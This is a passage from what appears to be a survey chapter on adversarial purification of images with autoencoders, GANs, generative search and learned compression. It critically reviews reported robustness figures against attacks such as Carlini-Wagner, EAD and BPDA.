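The main test used oblivious attacks. Meng and Chen call these black-box attacks, although the attacker knew everything about the classifier, including its weights. DeepFool, one of the attacks in the table, repeatedly moves the input towards the nearest decision boundary.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy, without → with MagNet | CIFAR-10 accuracy, without → with MagNet |
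|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% → 99.1% | 90.6% → 86.8% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% → 99.4% | 4.5% → 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0% → 99.5% | 0% → 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0% → 99.8% | 0% → 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0% → 92.0% | 0% → 77.5% |

Some of these figures are higher for attacked images than for clean ones. This is possible because Meng and Chen count an attacked image as correct if MagNet either classifies it correctly or rejects it. A system that rejected every attacked image would score 100% without repairing any of them. The figures are therefore not robust accuracy in the usual sense, and we can't tell from them alone how much the reconstruction contributed.

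Meng and Chen studied the reformer and the detectors separately by varying the confidence of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is the margin by which the wrong label should win. The reformer corrected many low-confidence examples, which involve small changes, while the detectors flagged high-confidence examples, which involve larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the combined score dipped at intermediate confidence, where the reformer was already failing and the detectors were not yet working well, but it stayed above 80%.

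An attacker who knew the reformer's weights fooled it every time. Meng and Chen did not expect to prevent this, so they tried to keep the attacker guessing instead. They trained several autoencoders together with the loss

Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), m(x)),

where MSE is the mean squared error and m(x) is the average of all the reconstructions. The first term makes each autoencoder accurate, and the second rewards it for differing from the average. The defender then picks one at random for each session or even each image.

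A grey-box attacker knows the defence's design, training data and training procedure, but not its weights. Meng and Chen tested this case with eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10. They removed the detectors because the original Carlini-Wagner attack could handle only one network's decision. Accuracy was about 0% when the attack and the defence used the same autoencoder, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when they used different ones. When the defence chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was about 81%, which is the average of seven scores of roughly 92.5% and one of zero.

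The 81% depends on an attacker who prepares for only one autoencoder. Meng and Chen argued that a real attacker would have to fool all of them at once and that this would be hard, but their experiment did not include such an attack.

### Breaking MagNet with and without knowledge of it

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, carried out that attack without access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, none of which belonged to the defender's set of 16, and looked for one small change that would fool all 32. Their attack minimises

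‖x′ − x‖² + c Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0).

Here Rⱼ is a reformer, and ℓ is small when the classifier gives the reconstruction the attacker's target label. Dⱼ is a detector's score and τⱼ its threshold, so the last term is zero when no detector raises an alarm. Carlini and Wagner also set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, ten times the rate they reported for the real defender. An image that passed these stricter detectors was more likely to pass the defender's too.

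The attack transferred to the defender's system in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. It required an average Euclidean distortion of 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an attack on the undefended classifier. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.45 changes each color value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. MagNet thus made the attack somewhat harder, but choosing the autoencoder at random helped little because autoencoders trained for the same task have similar weaknesses.

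The same paper examines APE-GAN, a one-pass purifier trained as part of a generative adversarial network, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the purifier's output from real images. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time when its loss included the purifier. The attacked images averaged a distance of 4.3 from the originals before purification and 5.8 after it, so the purifier amplified the attack, as Gu and Rigazio's distortion figures suggest their autoencoders could.

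A defender might reply that Carlini and Wagner's attacker still had to know that MagNet was in use. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, removed that condition. Their elastic-net attack, EAD, is computed against the classifier alone and minimises

c · h(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β‖x′ − x‖₁,

where h is the Carlini-Wagner loss. The last term, the sum of all the pixel changes, is the only addition to the Carlini-Wagner attack. After each gradient step, EAD restores any pixel that has moved by β or less and pulls every other pixel back by β. The perturbation ends up concentrated in the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

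The following table compares the attacks. The figures in brackets are average L2 distortions.

| Attack on MagNet | Attacker's knowledge of MagNet | Success on MNIST | Success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, run by Lu and colleagues | None | 10% (1.48) | 52% (0.13) |
| EAD, run by Lu and colleagues | None | 90.2% (2.80) | 79.8% (0.81) |
| Transfer from 32 autoencoders, by Carlini and Wagner | Design, but not weights | 99% (2.25) | 100% (0.45) |

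EAD's higher success came with much larger L2 distortion. The larger distortion alone doesn't explain its success, because Lu and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at higher confidence, which increases its distortion, and it did no better. Knowledge of the defence still helped. Carlini and Wagner's attacker, who knew the defence, succeeded more often even though it had to produce a chosen label rather than any wrong one. For seven of the eight EAD settings on MNIST, Lu and colleagues report a smaller L1 distortion than L2 distortion. This is impossible for the standard norms, so the L1 figures can't be taken at face value.

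Another reason for caution is that Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce its published results. This may be why even the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 52% of the time on CIFAR-10. But they also tried to strengthen the copy, partly on Meng's advice. Adding Jensen-Shannon detectors on MNIST reduced EAD's best success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of filters per layer from 3 to 256 raised EAD's success rate from 79.8% to 93.7%. The larger autoencoders were better at stopping the Carlini-Wagner attack, so testing with that attack alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

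### Matching the classifier's features

MagNet's autoencoders learn to reproduce pixels, and small errors in pixels can grow as they pass through the classifier. Liao and colleagues therefore changed the target. Their denoiser D receives an attacked image x* and minimises

‖f_l(D(x*)) − f_l(x)‖₁,

where f_l is the output of layer l of the fixed classifier and x is the clean image. They tried the last convolutional layer and the raw class scores as targets. They also tried training on the classifier's ordinary loss, which requires labels. The denoiser predicts the perturbation and subtracts it from the input, so it doesn't have to redraw the whole picture.

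This took little data and computation to train. Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked versions of 30,000 ImageNet images and trained for at most 30 epochs, or passes through the data. The adversarially trained network they compared it with used all 1.2 million images for about 200 epochs. Under oblivious attack at ε = 16/255, the version that matched class scores reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the adversarially trained network. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%.

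The denoiser also worked with classifiers and classes that were not used to train it. ResNet reached 71.7% accuracy in the corresponding test with a denoiser trained using an Inception classifier, compared with 72.9% with one trained using ResNet itself. Another denoiser, trained on 750 of the 1,000 classes, still gave 65.7% accuracy on the remaining 250.

Liao and colleagues compared the denoiser's predicted perturbation with the real one and found that the two were strongly correlated, but the denoiser tended to subtract too much. It also added changes of its own that made the image easier to classify. They describe it as an "anti-adversarial transformer".

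The denoiser learned to counter a fixed set of perturbations, all computed in advance against classifiers without a denoiser, and nothing in its training penalised new weaknesses in the combined network. This helps to explain why it did so well in the original tests but failed completely when Athalye and Carlini attacked the full system. They note that Carlini and Wagner defined the oblivious attacker only as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences fail even against it, and they consider success against such an attacker far from enough to make a defence useful.

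### Training on attacks against the full system

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, kept the external denoiser but computed new attacks through it at every training step. They leave the classifier's parameters θ fixed and choose the autoencoder's parameters φ to minimise the average of

max L(θ; AE_φ(x + δ), y) + λ D(AE_φ(x), x),

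where the maximum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget. The first term is the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues applied to f(g(x)), except that only g can change. The second term keeps clean images close to their originals. The MNIST autoencoder didn't need it, so Li and colleagues set λ to 0 there and to 1 on CIFAR-10.

They attacked the full systems with 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, using 1,000 test images for each attack.

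| Defence | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-matching denoiser of Liao and colleagues | 98.3% | 1.3% | 83.3% | 9.7% |
| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 99.1% | 94.8% | 63.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 99.5% | 97.2% | 71.1% | 48.2% |

Both denoisers were trained on attacked images, but the attacks differed, which accounts for the large gap between them under PGD. This gap is the best evidence in this line of work that a one-pass autoencoder can shrink some harmful directions instead of just shifting the effect. On CIFAR-10, the defense causes a large drop in clean accuracy from the undefended classifier's 89.2%. Training the classifier directly also gave better results on every measure in the table, as expected when the whole network can adapt and not just the front.

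The PGD figures are probably somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues tested with the same attack settings they used in training. Their results under the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, 0.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.7% on MNIST, are harder to interpret. This attack has no fixed perturbation budget, so it should eventually fool any classifier, and near-zero accuracy is not very informative without the size of the changes. The 82.7% is more worrying, because it suggests the attack stopped too early or had trouble with the gradients.

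The practical argument for this design is that one round of adversarial training can protect several classifiers. Li and colleagues estimate that such training adds 10 to 30 times the computation of ordinary training. On MNIST, an autoencoder trained with one convolutional network gave three other convolutional networks 88.2% to 90.9% accuracy under PGD attacks on the autoencoder and classifier together. A network without convolutional layers reached only 71.8%, but training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised that to 85.4%. Li and colleagues did not test transfer on CIFAR-10, where it would be harder.

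Naseer (2020), in *A Self supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, later combined the two changes of target by training a purifier adversarially on a signal from a network's deep features. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) presents a denoising autoencoder whose claimed white-box protection depends on the purifier being non-differentiable. BPDA was designed to get around non-differentiability, so this is a weak reason to expect robustness.

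### Learned image compression

A lossy image compressor is also an autoencoder, and whatever its short code leaves out is lost. Older methods such as JPEG follow fixed rules, while newer ones are neural networks, often similar to VAEs. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several compressors as purifiers on ImageNet.

Learned compressors typically minimise

rate + λ · distortion − β · realism.

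The rate is the expected number of bits in the code, and distortion is the distance between the original and the reconstruction. Realism measures how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images, whether or not each one matches its original. For example, a compressor with high realism generates plausible leaves on a tree that one with low realism may blur. Beyond a certain point, reducing distortion makes realism worse, and vice versa.

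Two of the models, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting. Räber and colleagues compared these settings, and compared Hyperprior, a model trained for low distortion, with HiFiC, a related model trained for realism. They used white-box PGD and several adaptive attacks. Two of the adaptive attacks used BPDA, one with the identity function and the other with a second network trained to imitate the compressor. A third was designed to make the reconstruction as bad as possible, and a fourth took gradients from the same compressor at a different realism setting. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy under the most effective attack they ran on each model.

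| Compressor | Realism | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Low | 70.3% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.7% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | High | 61.5% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| ELIC | Low | 60.0% | 16.4% | 5.0% |
| CRDR | Low | 46.0% | 16.3% | 8.6% |
| CRDR | High | 61.7% | 34.5% | 21.2% |
| MRIC | Low | 52.8% | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| MRIC | High | 63.1% | 39.0% | 21.1% |

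Hyperprior's results show how misleading a white-box test can be. Its accuracy under ordinary PGD at 8/255 was 78.72%, almost the same as without an attack, but it fell to 0.02% when the attack used the imitation network. An oblivious attack reduced accuracy to 27.16%, so attackers did better by ignoring the purifier than by using its gradients.

Räber and colleagues checked whether those gradients contained any information by replacing them with random numbers and running PGD for 400 steps. Accuracy was 78.74% with random numbers and 79.18% with the real gradients, so Hyperprior's apparent robustness came entirely from gradient masking.

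For CRDR, they also raised the perturbation budget to 16/255, where 400-step PGD reduced accuracy to 1.3% even at high realism. This shows that CRDR's gradients are still useful to an attacker. They then measured how jagged the loss is around an image. The standard deviation of the loss surface was 0.33 at low realism and 0.32 at high realism, compared with 0.05 for the classifier alone. From this they conclude that the compressor may mask gradients somewhat, but that more realism doesn't add to the masking.

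That conclusion seems reasonable for the comparison between settings, but it does not make the headline figures reliable. Those came mostly from 10-step attacks. On a sample of 5,000 images, CRDR's accuracy at ε = 8/255 kept falling as the attack ran longer:

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 1.7% | 7.5% |
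| 400 | 1.5% | 6.5% |

At ε = 4/255, accuracy after 400 attack steps was 19.2% at high realism and 7.7% at low realism. Part of this difference exists without any attack, because the realistic reconstructions are easier to classify. But clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference, since the high-realism setting kept about 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism setting about 17%.

Räber and colleagues attribute the advantage to realism, which keeps the reconstruction similar to the images the classifier was trained on and covers the perturbation with invented detail. Results within CRDR and within MRIC support this. The pattern is less clear across models. ELIC with low realism did better than HiFiC at 4/255, and CRDR at its low setting did better than HiFiC at both budgets, so the compressor's design evidently matters too.

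The same four researchers had earlier argued that compressing an image repeatedly strengthens the defence, but here they largely withdrew the claim. The extra rounds had mostly made the gradient useless to the attacker. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 67.9% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when the attacker used the gradient of a single round.

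Finally, they placed CRDR in front of eleven classifiers that already ranked among the most robust on ImageNet. Accuracy fell for all eleven, both on clean images and at every perturbation budget tested. At 4/255, the classifiers scored between 58% and 71% on their own and between 52% and 67% with CRDR. They should have gained accuracy too if the compressor removed a useful share of each perturbation while doing little other damage. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression may discard features that robust classifiers rely on, or that these classifiers are too closely fitted to clean images and to the kind of noise PGD produces, but they leave open which explanation is right.

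## Searching a generative model for a clean version of the input

A one-pass autoencoder computes its output directly from the input. Other purifiers search at test time, changing an image or a latent code step by step until the result is a plausible clean image under a generative model. These purifiers differ mainly in what they optimise, which may be the probability of the image, its distance from the input or its reconstruction error.

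### Why the search is slow and hard to differentiate

Each step of the search runs the generative model at least once, and most methods also compute a gradient through it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that run an iterative procedure at test time. The seven that purify the input made classification 4 to 518 times slower.

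The loop also makes an attacker's gradient difficult to compute. Suppose the purifier reduces an error E(x, z) by adjusting a code z over L steps, with z_{k+1} = z_k − η∇_z E(x, z_k). To attack the full system, the attacker needs to know how the final code depends on the input x. Differentiating one step gives

dz_{k+1}/dx = (I − ηH_k) · dz_k/dx − ηM_k,

where H_k contains the second derivatives of E with respect to z, and M_k the mixed derivatives with respect to z and x. An early step's effect on the final code passes through the factor (I − ηH) of every later step. If each factor multiplies it by 0.9, less than a billionth is left after 200 steps. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 200 million times.

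None of this makes adversarial examples rarer. BPDA avoids backpropagating through the loop, but Croce and colleagues warn that the version that uses the identity for the backward pass can be weaker against procedures with many iterations. High accuracy under BPDA is therefore not conclusive evidence of robustness either.

### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, use a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value of an image from the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

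p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

They found that adversarial examples usually had a much lower probability than clean images. Their purifier therefore looks for the most probable image in a small box around the input:

max p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend.

A standard gradient-based optimiser did badly at this search, and from most starting points it even reduced the image's probability. PixelDefend instead works through the image in the PixelCNN's order. For each value, it computes the probabilities of all 256 possible settings, given the values it has already replaced, and picks the most probable one within ε_defend of the original. This doesn't guarantee the most probable image overall, because an early choice may force less probable ones later. PixelDefend processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics processor.

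If the purifier can change each value only slightly, much of the attack survives. If it can make very large changes, every input turns into the same most probable image, and the classifier can no longer tell the inputs apart. For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 steps out of 255. Under oblivious attacks of up to 8 steps, purification raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. The best combination reached 70% under attack and 90% on clean images. It used a classifier trained on FGSM examples and left images unchanged if they were already probable enough, but Song and colleagues set the probability threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks.

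Song and colleagues also tried to attack the full system by differentiating through it. Processing 100 images took about 10 hours, and because the gradients vanished, the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that such examples are hard to find. But the BPDA attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also found that placing PixelDefend in front of a classifier trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues made it no more robust.

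### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, search over latent codes instead of pixels. They train a generative adversarial network on clean images and keep its generator G, which turns a short random code z into an image. To purify an input x, they look for the code whose image is closest to it:

z* = argmin_z ‖G(z) − x‖², and g(x) = G(z*).

The search starts from R random codes, takes L steps of gradient descent from each, and keeps the best result. With 10 restarts, the longest timed searches took 0.675 seconds per image. One-pass designs such as PuVAE, a VAE conditioned on the class label, avoid this delay.

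Restarts matter because the search can get stuck at a code whose image is a poor match. On MNIST with L = 100 steps, raising the number of restarts R from 1 to 20 increased clean accuracy from 70% to 99.7%. Accuracy under an FGSM attack computed on a substitute classifier rose from 53% to 95%. With R = 10, accuracy under the same attack peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600, although clean accuracy kept rising. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search begins to reproduce the adversarial noise too, so stopping early provides some of the protection.

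In Samangouei and colleagues' white-box tests on MNIST, where the attacks had to differentiate through the search loop, accuracy was between 91.6% and 98.9% across four classifiers and three attacks, compared with at most 19.1% for MagNet. One classifier's accuracy under FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200, and they concluded that more steps make the defence more robust. More steps improve the reconstruction but also worsen the attacker's gradient, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. Athalye and colleagues point out that even with no limit on distortion, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time, which suggests that poor gradients limited the attack.

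To avoid the loop, they searched for adversarial examples among the generator's own images, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong. Each step only requires a gradient through G and the classifier. This attack always succeeded, with an average distortion only 1.46 times what the undefended classifier required. The real, imperfect search disturbed many of these examples, however, and a separate BPDA attack left 55% accuracy.

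Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, which they revised in 2019, showed that most of this remaining accuracy was also due to weak attacks. They looked for a generated image that the classifier would still get wrong if the search landed slightly off target. Their attack maximises

E[ℓ′(f(G(z) + σu), y)],

where ℓ′ grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, u is a random direction and G(z) has to stay within the distortion limit around x. They used the average distortion that Athalye and colleagues had reported as their maximum. Accuracy fell to 3%, or 5% with the search settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. Defense-GAN's imperfect search had therefore mostly hidden the adversarial effect.

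Replacing the generator with a VAE's decoder doesn't solve the problem. Jalal and colleagues describe a general scheme that works with either and rejects any input too far from its nearest generated image. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by searching for pairs of codes that produce similar images with different labels. This attack is unusually powerful because the attacker chooses both images instead of starting from a given one. Adding these pairs to ordinary adversarial training raised an MNIST classifier's robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5 to 96.3%, compared with 91.9% for the best earlier method.

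### Changing the image to lower its reconstruction error

An autoencoder can also guide a search over pixels. Instead of passing the reconstruction to the classifier, the purifier changes the input until the autoencoder reproduces it more accurately:

x ← x − α∇ₓ‖x − dec(enc(x))‖².

*Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* applies this update with an autoencoder trained to remove random noise. Its main advantage is keeping image details that a reconstruction would blur. On CIFAR-10, using the autoencoder's output directly gave 79.0% clean accuracy and 36.7% under an iterative oblivious attack. Updating the input fifteen times instead raised these figures to 85.3% and 69.4%. A refined version adds random noise at each step and stops reducing the error once it reaches the average for clean images. It scored 90.8% and 72.9%.

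The paper also tests two counter-attacks:

- Counter-attack A approximates the whole search by one pass through the autoencoder, which the attacker can differentiate.
- Counter-attack B tries to fool the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low, so that the search has little to correct.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the search was 68.0% under attack A and 50.7% under attack B, compared with 19.9% and 27.5% when the classifier received the autoencoder's output. It is not entirely clear what these attacks computed, because the printed formula for A omits the autoencoder and the one for B adds the reconstruction error with a plus sign, which would increase the error unless its weight is negative.

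Even if both attacks worked as described, an earlier case gives reason for caution. In *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) purify an image by reducing a loss that requires no label, such as reconstruction error. They tried an attack much like B and concluded that their defence was not straightforward to attack, even for someone who knew about this loss. They reported 51.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Croce and colleagues later reduced to 3.7% by applying BPDA along the path of intermediate images the purifier produces.

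### Training the VAE and the classifier together

If the classifier and the autoencoder learn separately, a perturbation can change the predicted label while hardly affecting the reconstruction. The search then has almost no error to reduce. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, try to prevent this by making both depend on the same latent code. Their classifier reads the VAE's code z, and training maximises

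ELBO(x) + λ E[log h_y(z)].

The ELBO is the VAE's usual objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises unusual codes. The second term rewards a high probability h_y(z) for the correct label. At test time, the purifier changes the image to raise the ELBO, altering each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It runs 32 steps from each of 16 random starting points and keeps the best result.

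Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which this kind of purification would be certain to work. Suppose that people would give the same label to every image within a distance τ of x, and that the autoencoder reconstructs x with an error of κ. Suppose also that the classifier always gives a code the label that people would give to its decoded image. The attacker moves the image by at most (τ − κ)/2, the purifier moves it by at most the same distance, and the purified image's reconstruction error is at most κ. By the triangle inequality, the reconstruction is then no further from x than

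(τ − κ)/2 + (τ − κ)/2 + κ = τ.

People would therefore still give it the right label, and so would the classifier. The difficult condition is that the classifier and decoder must agree for every code. Joint training encourages this but can't guarantee it.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. The AutoAttack column is for attacks that ignore the search.

| System | Clean accuracy, without → with search | AutoAttack, with search | BPDA, with search |
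|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, small network | 91.0% → 87.8% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| VAE, small network | 91.8% → 78.0% | 58.8% | 47.4% |
| VAE, ResNet-50 | 94.8% → 85.1% | 63.2% | 57.2% |
| VAE, adversarially trained network | 87.4% → 85.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |

The plain autoencoder also had a classifier on its latent code, but its search only reduced reconstruction error, and BPDA defeated it almost completely. The VAE did far better, which supports the idea that the structure of the latent space matters. Its advantage over adversarial training is less clear, because the adversarially trained network already had 58.7% accuracy under AutoAttack without the search. The search added about two points at most and made the ResNet-50 system roughly 102 times slower.

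The method did much worse on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy fell from 72.4% to 43.0% and accuracy under the BPDA attack was only 16.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-100 having 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, which makes it harder to learn what each class looks like.

### PurSAMERE

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, look for a nearby image that a denoising network reproduces well on average after random noise has been added. If D is the denoiser and ξ is standard normal noise, they define the expected reconstruction error as

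R(x; σ) = (1/σ²) · E‖x − D(x + σξ)‖².

A low value at a single point could come from a mistake in the denoiser. The search therefore requires the error to stay low in the surrounding area as well:

min over x′ of max over e of R(x′ + e; σ), with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ and ‖e‖₂ ≤ 1.5.

Each step first moves the image a distance of 1.5 in the direction that raises the error fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the previous image and uses that gradient to lower the error, keeping the result within ρ of the input. The search repeats this for 232 noise levels, from large to small. Fixed random seeds make the process deterministic, so an attacker doesn't have to average over random runs.

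For small σ, and if the density p of natural images is smooth enough, the error is approximately

R(x; σ) ≈ d + σ²(‖∇log p(x)‖² + 2Δlog p(x)),

where d is the number of values in the image and Δ adds up the second derivatives. The squared gradient is zero at peaks of the density, but also at valleys and saddle points. The last term favours places where the density curves downwards, as it does at a peak. The search therefore tends to move towards a local peak in the density.

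Hoang and colleagues tested three search radii on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using 20-step attacks:

| Search radius ρ | Clean accuracy | Oblivious PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

With 200 BPDA steps, accuracy at the largest radius was 67.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. This is high for a system whose classifier had no adversarial training. However, the classifier did train on purified images, which may explain some of the robustness.

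The BPDA attacks approximate gradients by treating the entire search as the identity function. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this and use more steps, but extra steps don't help much if the direction is wrong. An attack with ε = 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most about 1.74 in L2 distance, so a radius of 3 lets the purifier move it further than the attacker can. The higher accuracy under BPDA with a larger radius may mean that the larger search removes more of the perturbation, or that the identity is a worse approximation for a purifier that makes larger changes.

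The accuracy of Yoon and colleagues' purifier, which also uses a denoising network, fell from the 69.7% reported under BPDA with EoT to 33.7% when Croce and colleagues computed gradients through the purifier itself. PurSAMERE may hold up better, but its 69.1% is only an upper limit until someone attacks it with more accurate gradients.

### When the perturbation leads to another likely image

A search for likelihood can reverse a perturbation that makes an image less likely. But an attacker may also find one that moves the image towards likely images of another class. The overall likelihood is a sum over classes,

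p(x) = Σ_c p(c) p(x | c),

so it doesn't matter to the search which class makes an image likely.

Suppose that images lie on a line, with cats most common at −1 and dogs at +1. The classifier's boundary is at 0, but the density is lowest at −0.1. If an attacker moves a cat from −0.9 to −0.75, a search for higher density moves it back towards −1. But if the attacker moves an unusual cat from −0.2 to −0.05, the density now rises towards +1. The classifier alone would still label this image correctly, but a purifier that can move it by the same distance, 0.15, takes it to +0.10, where the classifier labels it a dog.

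Song and colleagues note that PixelDefend's model easily detects changes that lower an image's probability, but not those that raise it. The version of PixelDefend that leaves probable images alone would not correct a change that raises the probability. PurSAMERE favors flat regions, but the area around a peak for the wrong class can be just as flat as the area around one for the correct class. The theoretical result behind PurSAMERE concerns convergence to a local peak, which may belong to the wrong class.

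The generated digits that fooled Defense-GAN's classifier pose a related problem because the search is unlikely to change them much. Yang and colleagues found that on MNIST, purification with a larger attack budget could change which digit the image showed.

On CIFAR-10, the results suggest that such perturbations are harder to find at ε = 8/255. The attack became less effective when it had to raise the ELBO as well as fool the classifier. The examples that did succeed seemed to change the content of the image more than ordinary attacks do. This evidence is limited because the attack did not account for the search itself.

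Joint training offers some protection. In Yang and colleagues' digit experiments, an attack that made the classifier output "2" often made the decoder produce something like a 2 as well. If the input still looked like a 7, the reconstruction error was large, and the search could reduce it by undoing the attack. But this error shrinks as the attacked image itself gets closer to a likely 2.

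## Reconstruction conditioned on the class label

A purifier that searches for likely images can drift towards the wrong class, because p(x) adds up the likelihoods of all the classes. An autoencoder given a class label c instead models p(x | c) and reconstructs the input as a member of that class.

### The conditional VAE

In a conditional VAE, the condition c enters in two places. The encoder receives it together with the image, and the decoder receives it together with the code z. Training maximises

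E_{q(z|x,c)}[log p(x|z,c)] − KL(q(z|x,c) ‖ p(z)),

which is a lower bound on log p(x|c). A class label usually takes the form of a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for each of the others.

For a handwritten digit, the code can then describe the slant and thickness of the strokes instead of which digit it is. Ideally, the same code with a different label produces a different digit in the same handwriting.

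Ordinary VAE training does little to encourage this behaviour. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out that knowing the label saves at most log C when encoding an image, where C is the number of classes, or 3.3 bits for ten classes. Their CIFAR-10 models needed about 3.5 bits for each colour value, or roughly 10,000 bits for a whole image, so ignoring the label would make the encoding only slightly longer.

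Using labels raises a further problem, because the label is known during training but has to be predicted at test time. The purifier could use the classifier's prediction, but a successful attack makes that prediction wrong, and the purifier would then redraw the image as the wrong class. (CARSO, a later purifier, conditions on the classifier's activations, which are available for any input.) Another option is to try every label.

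### PuVAE

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, took this approach. They train a conditional VAE with a 32-number code on clean images and their true labels, and minimise

0.01 · L_RC + 0.1 · L_KL + 10 · L_CE.

L_RC is the reconstruction loss and L_KL is the KL term. L_CE is low when a separate classifier with fixed weights assigns the reconstruction the same label that the decoder received. This third term encourages the VAE to use the label, which the other two hardly do.

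The loss weights favour typical examples of a class over faithful copies of the input. When Hwang and colleagues gave reconstruction more weight than the KL term, the decoder produced strange shapes. With the final weights, it produced a recognisable member of whichever class it was given, even if the input belonged to another class. These weights also gave the best defence.

At test time, PuVAE works as follows:

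1. It reconstructs the input once for each class label, so ten classes give ten reconstructions.
2. It computes the root mean square error between the input and each reconstruction.
3. It passes the closest reconstruction to the classifier.

Hwang and colleagues tested two classifiers per dataset under four attacks: FGSM, iterative FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, and Carlini-Wagner. The perturbation budget for the three FGSM attacks was 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale images of clothing), and 0.06, or about 15/255, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across attacks and classifiers.

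| Dataset | No attack, no purifier | Attack, no purifier | MagNet | Defense-GAN | PuVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3–99.5% | 0–28.9% | 18.8–86.3% | 85.3–90.8% | 81.3–92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.5% | 0–5.0% | 7.0–41.8% | 56.7–68.6% | 45.1–80.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3–82.1% | 0.3–9.9% | 15.7–40.1% | 28.1–38.1% | 31.7–36.4% |

On CIFAR-10, PuVAE's accuracy was poor and varied little between attacks. This suggests that the reconstructions were the main problem, but Hwang and colleagues' tables don't include accuracy on purified clean images, which would settle the question.

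PuVAE's clearest advantage over Defense-GAN is speed. It purified 128 MNIST images in 0.11 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 14.8 seconds with 200 steps and 20 candidates. When Hwang and colleagues set a one-second limit, one MNIST classifier was 69% to 74% accurate with Defense-GAN and 81% to 92% accurate with PuVAE. The speed advantage would shrink with more classes because PuVAE reconstructs each image once per class, so ImageNet would require 1,000 reconstructions per image.

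All the attacks were oblivious. The FGSM attacks also aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, on the mistaken assumption that targeted attacks are harder to defend against than untargeted ones. As Tramèr and colleagues note, a model that withstands untargeted attacks also withstands targeted ones, so a defence should be tested against untargeted attacks.

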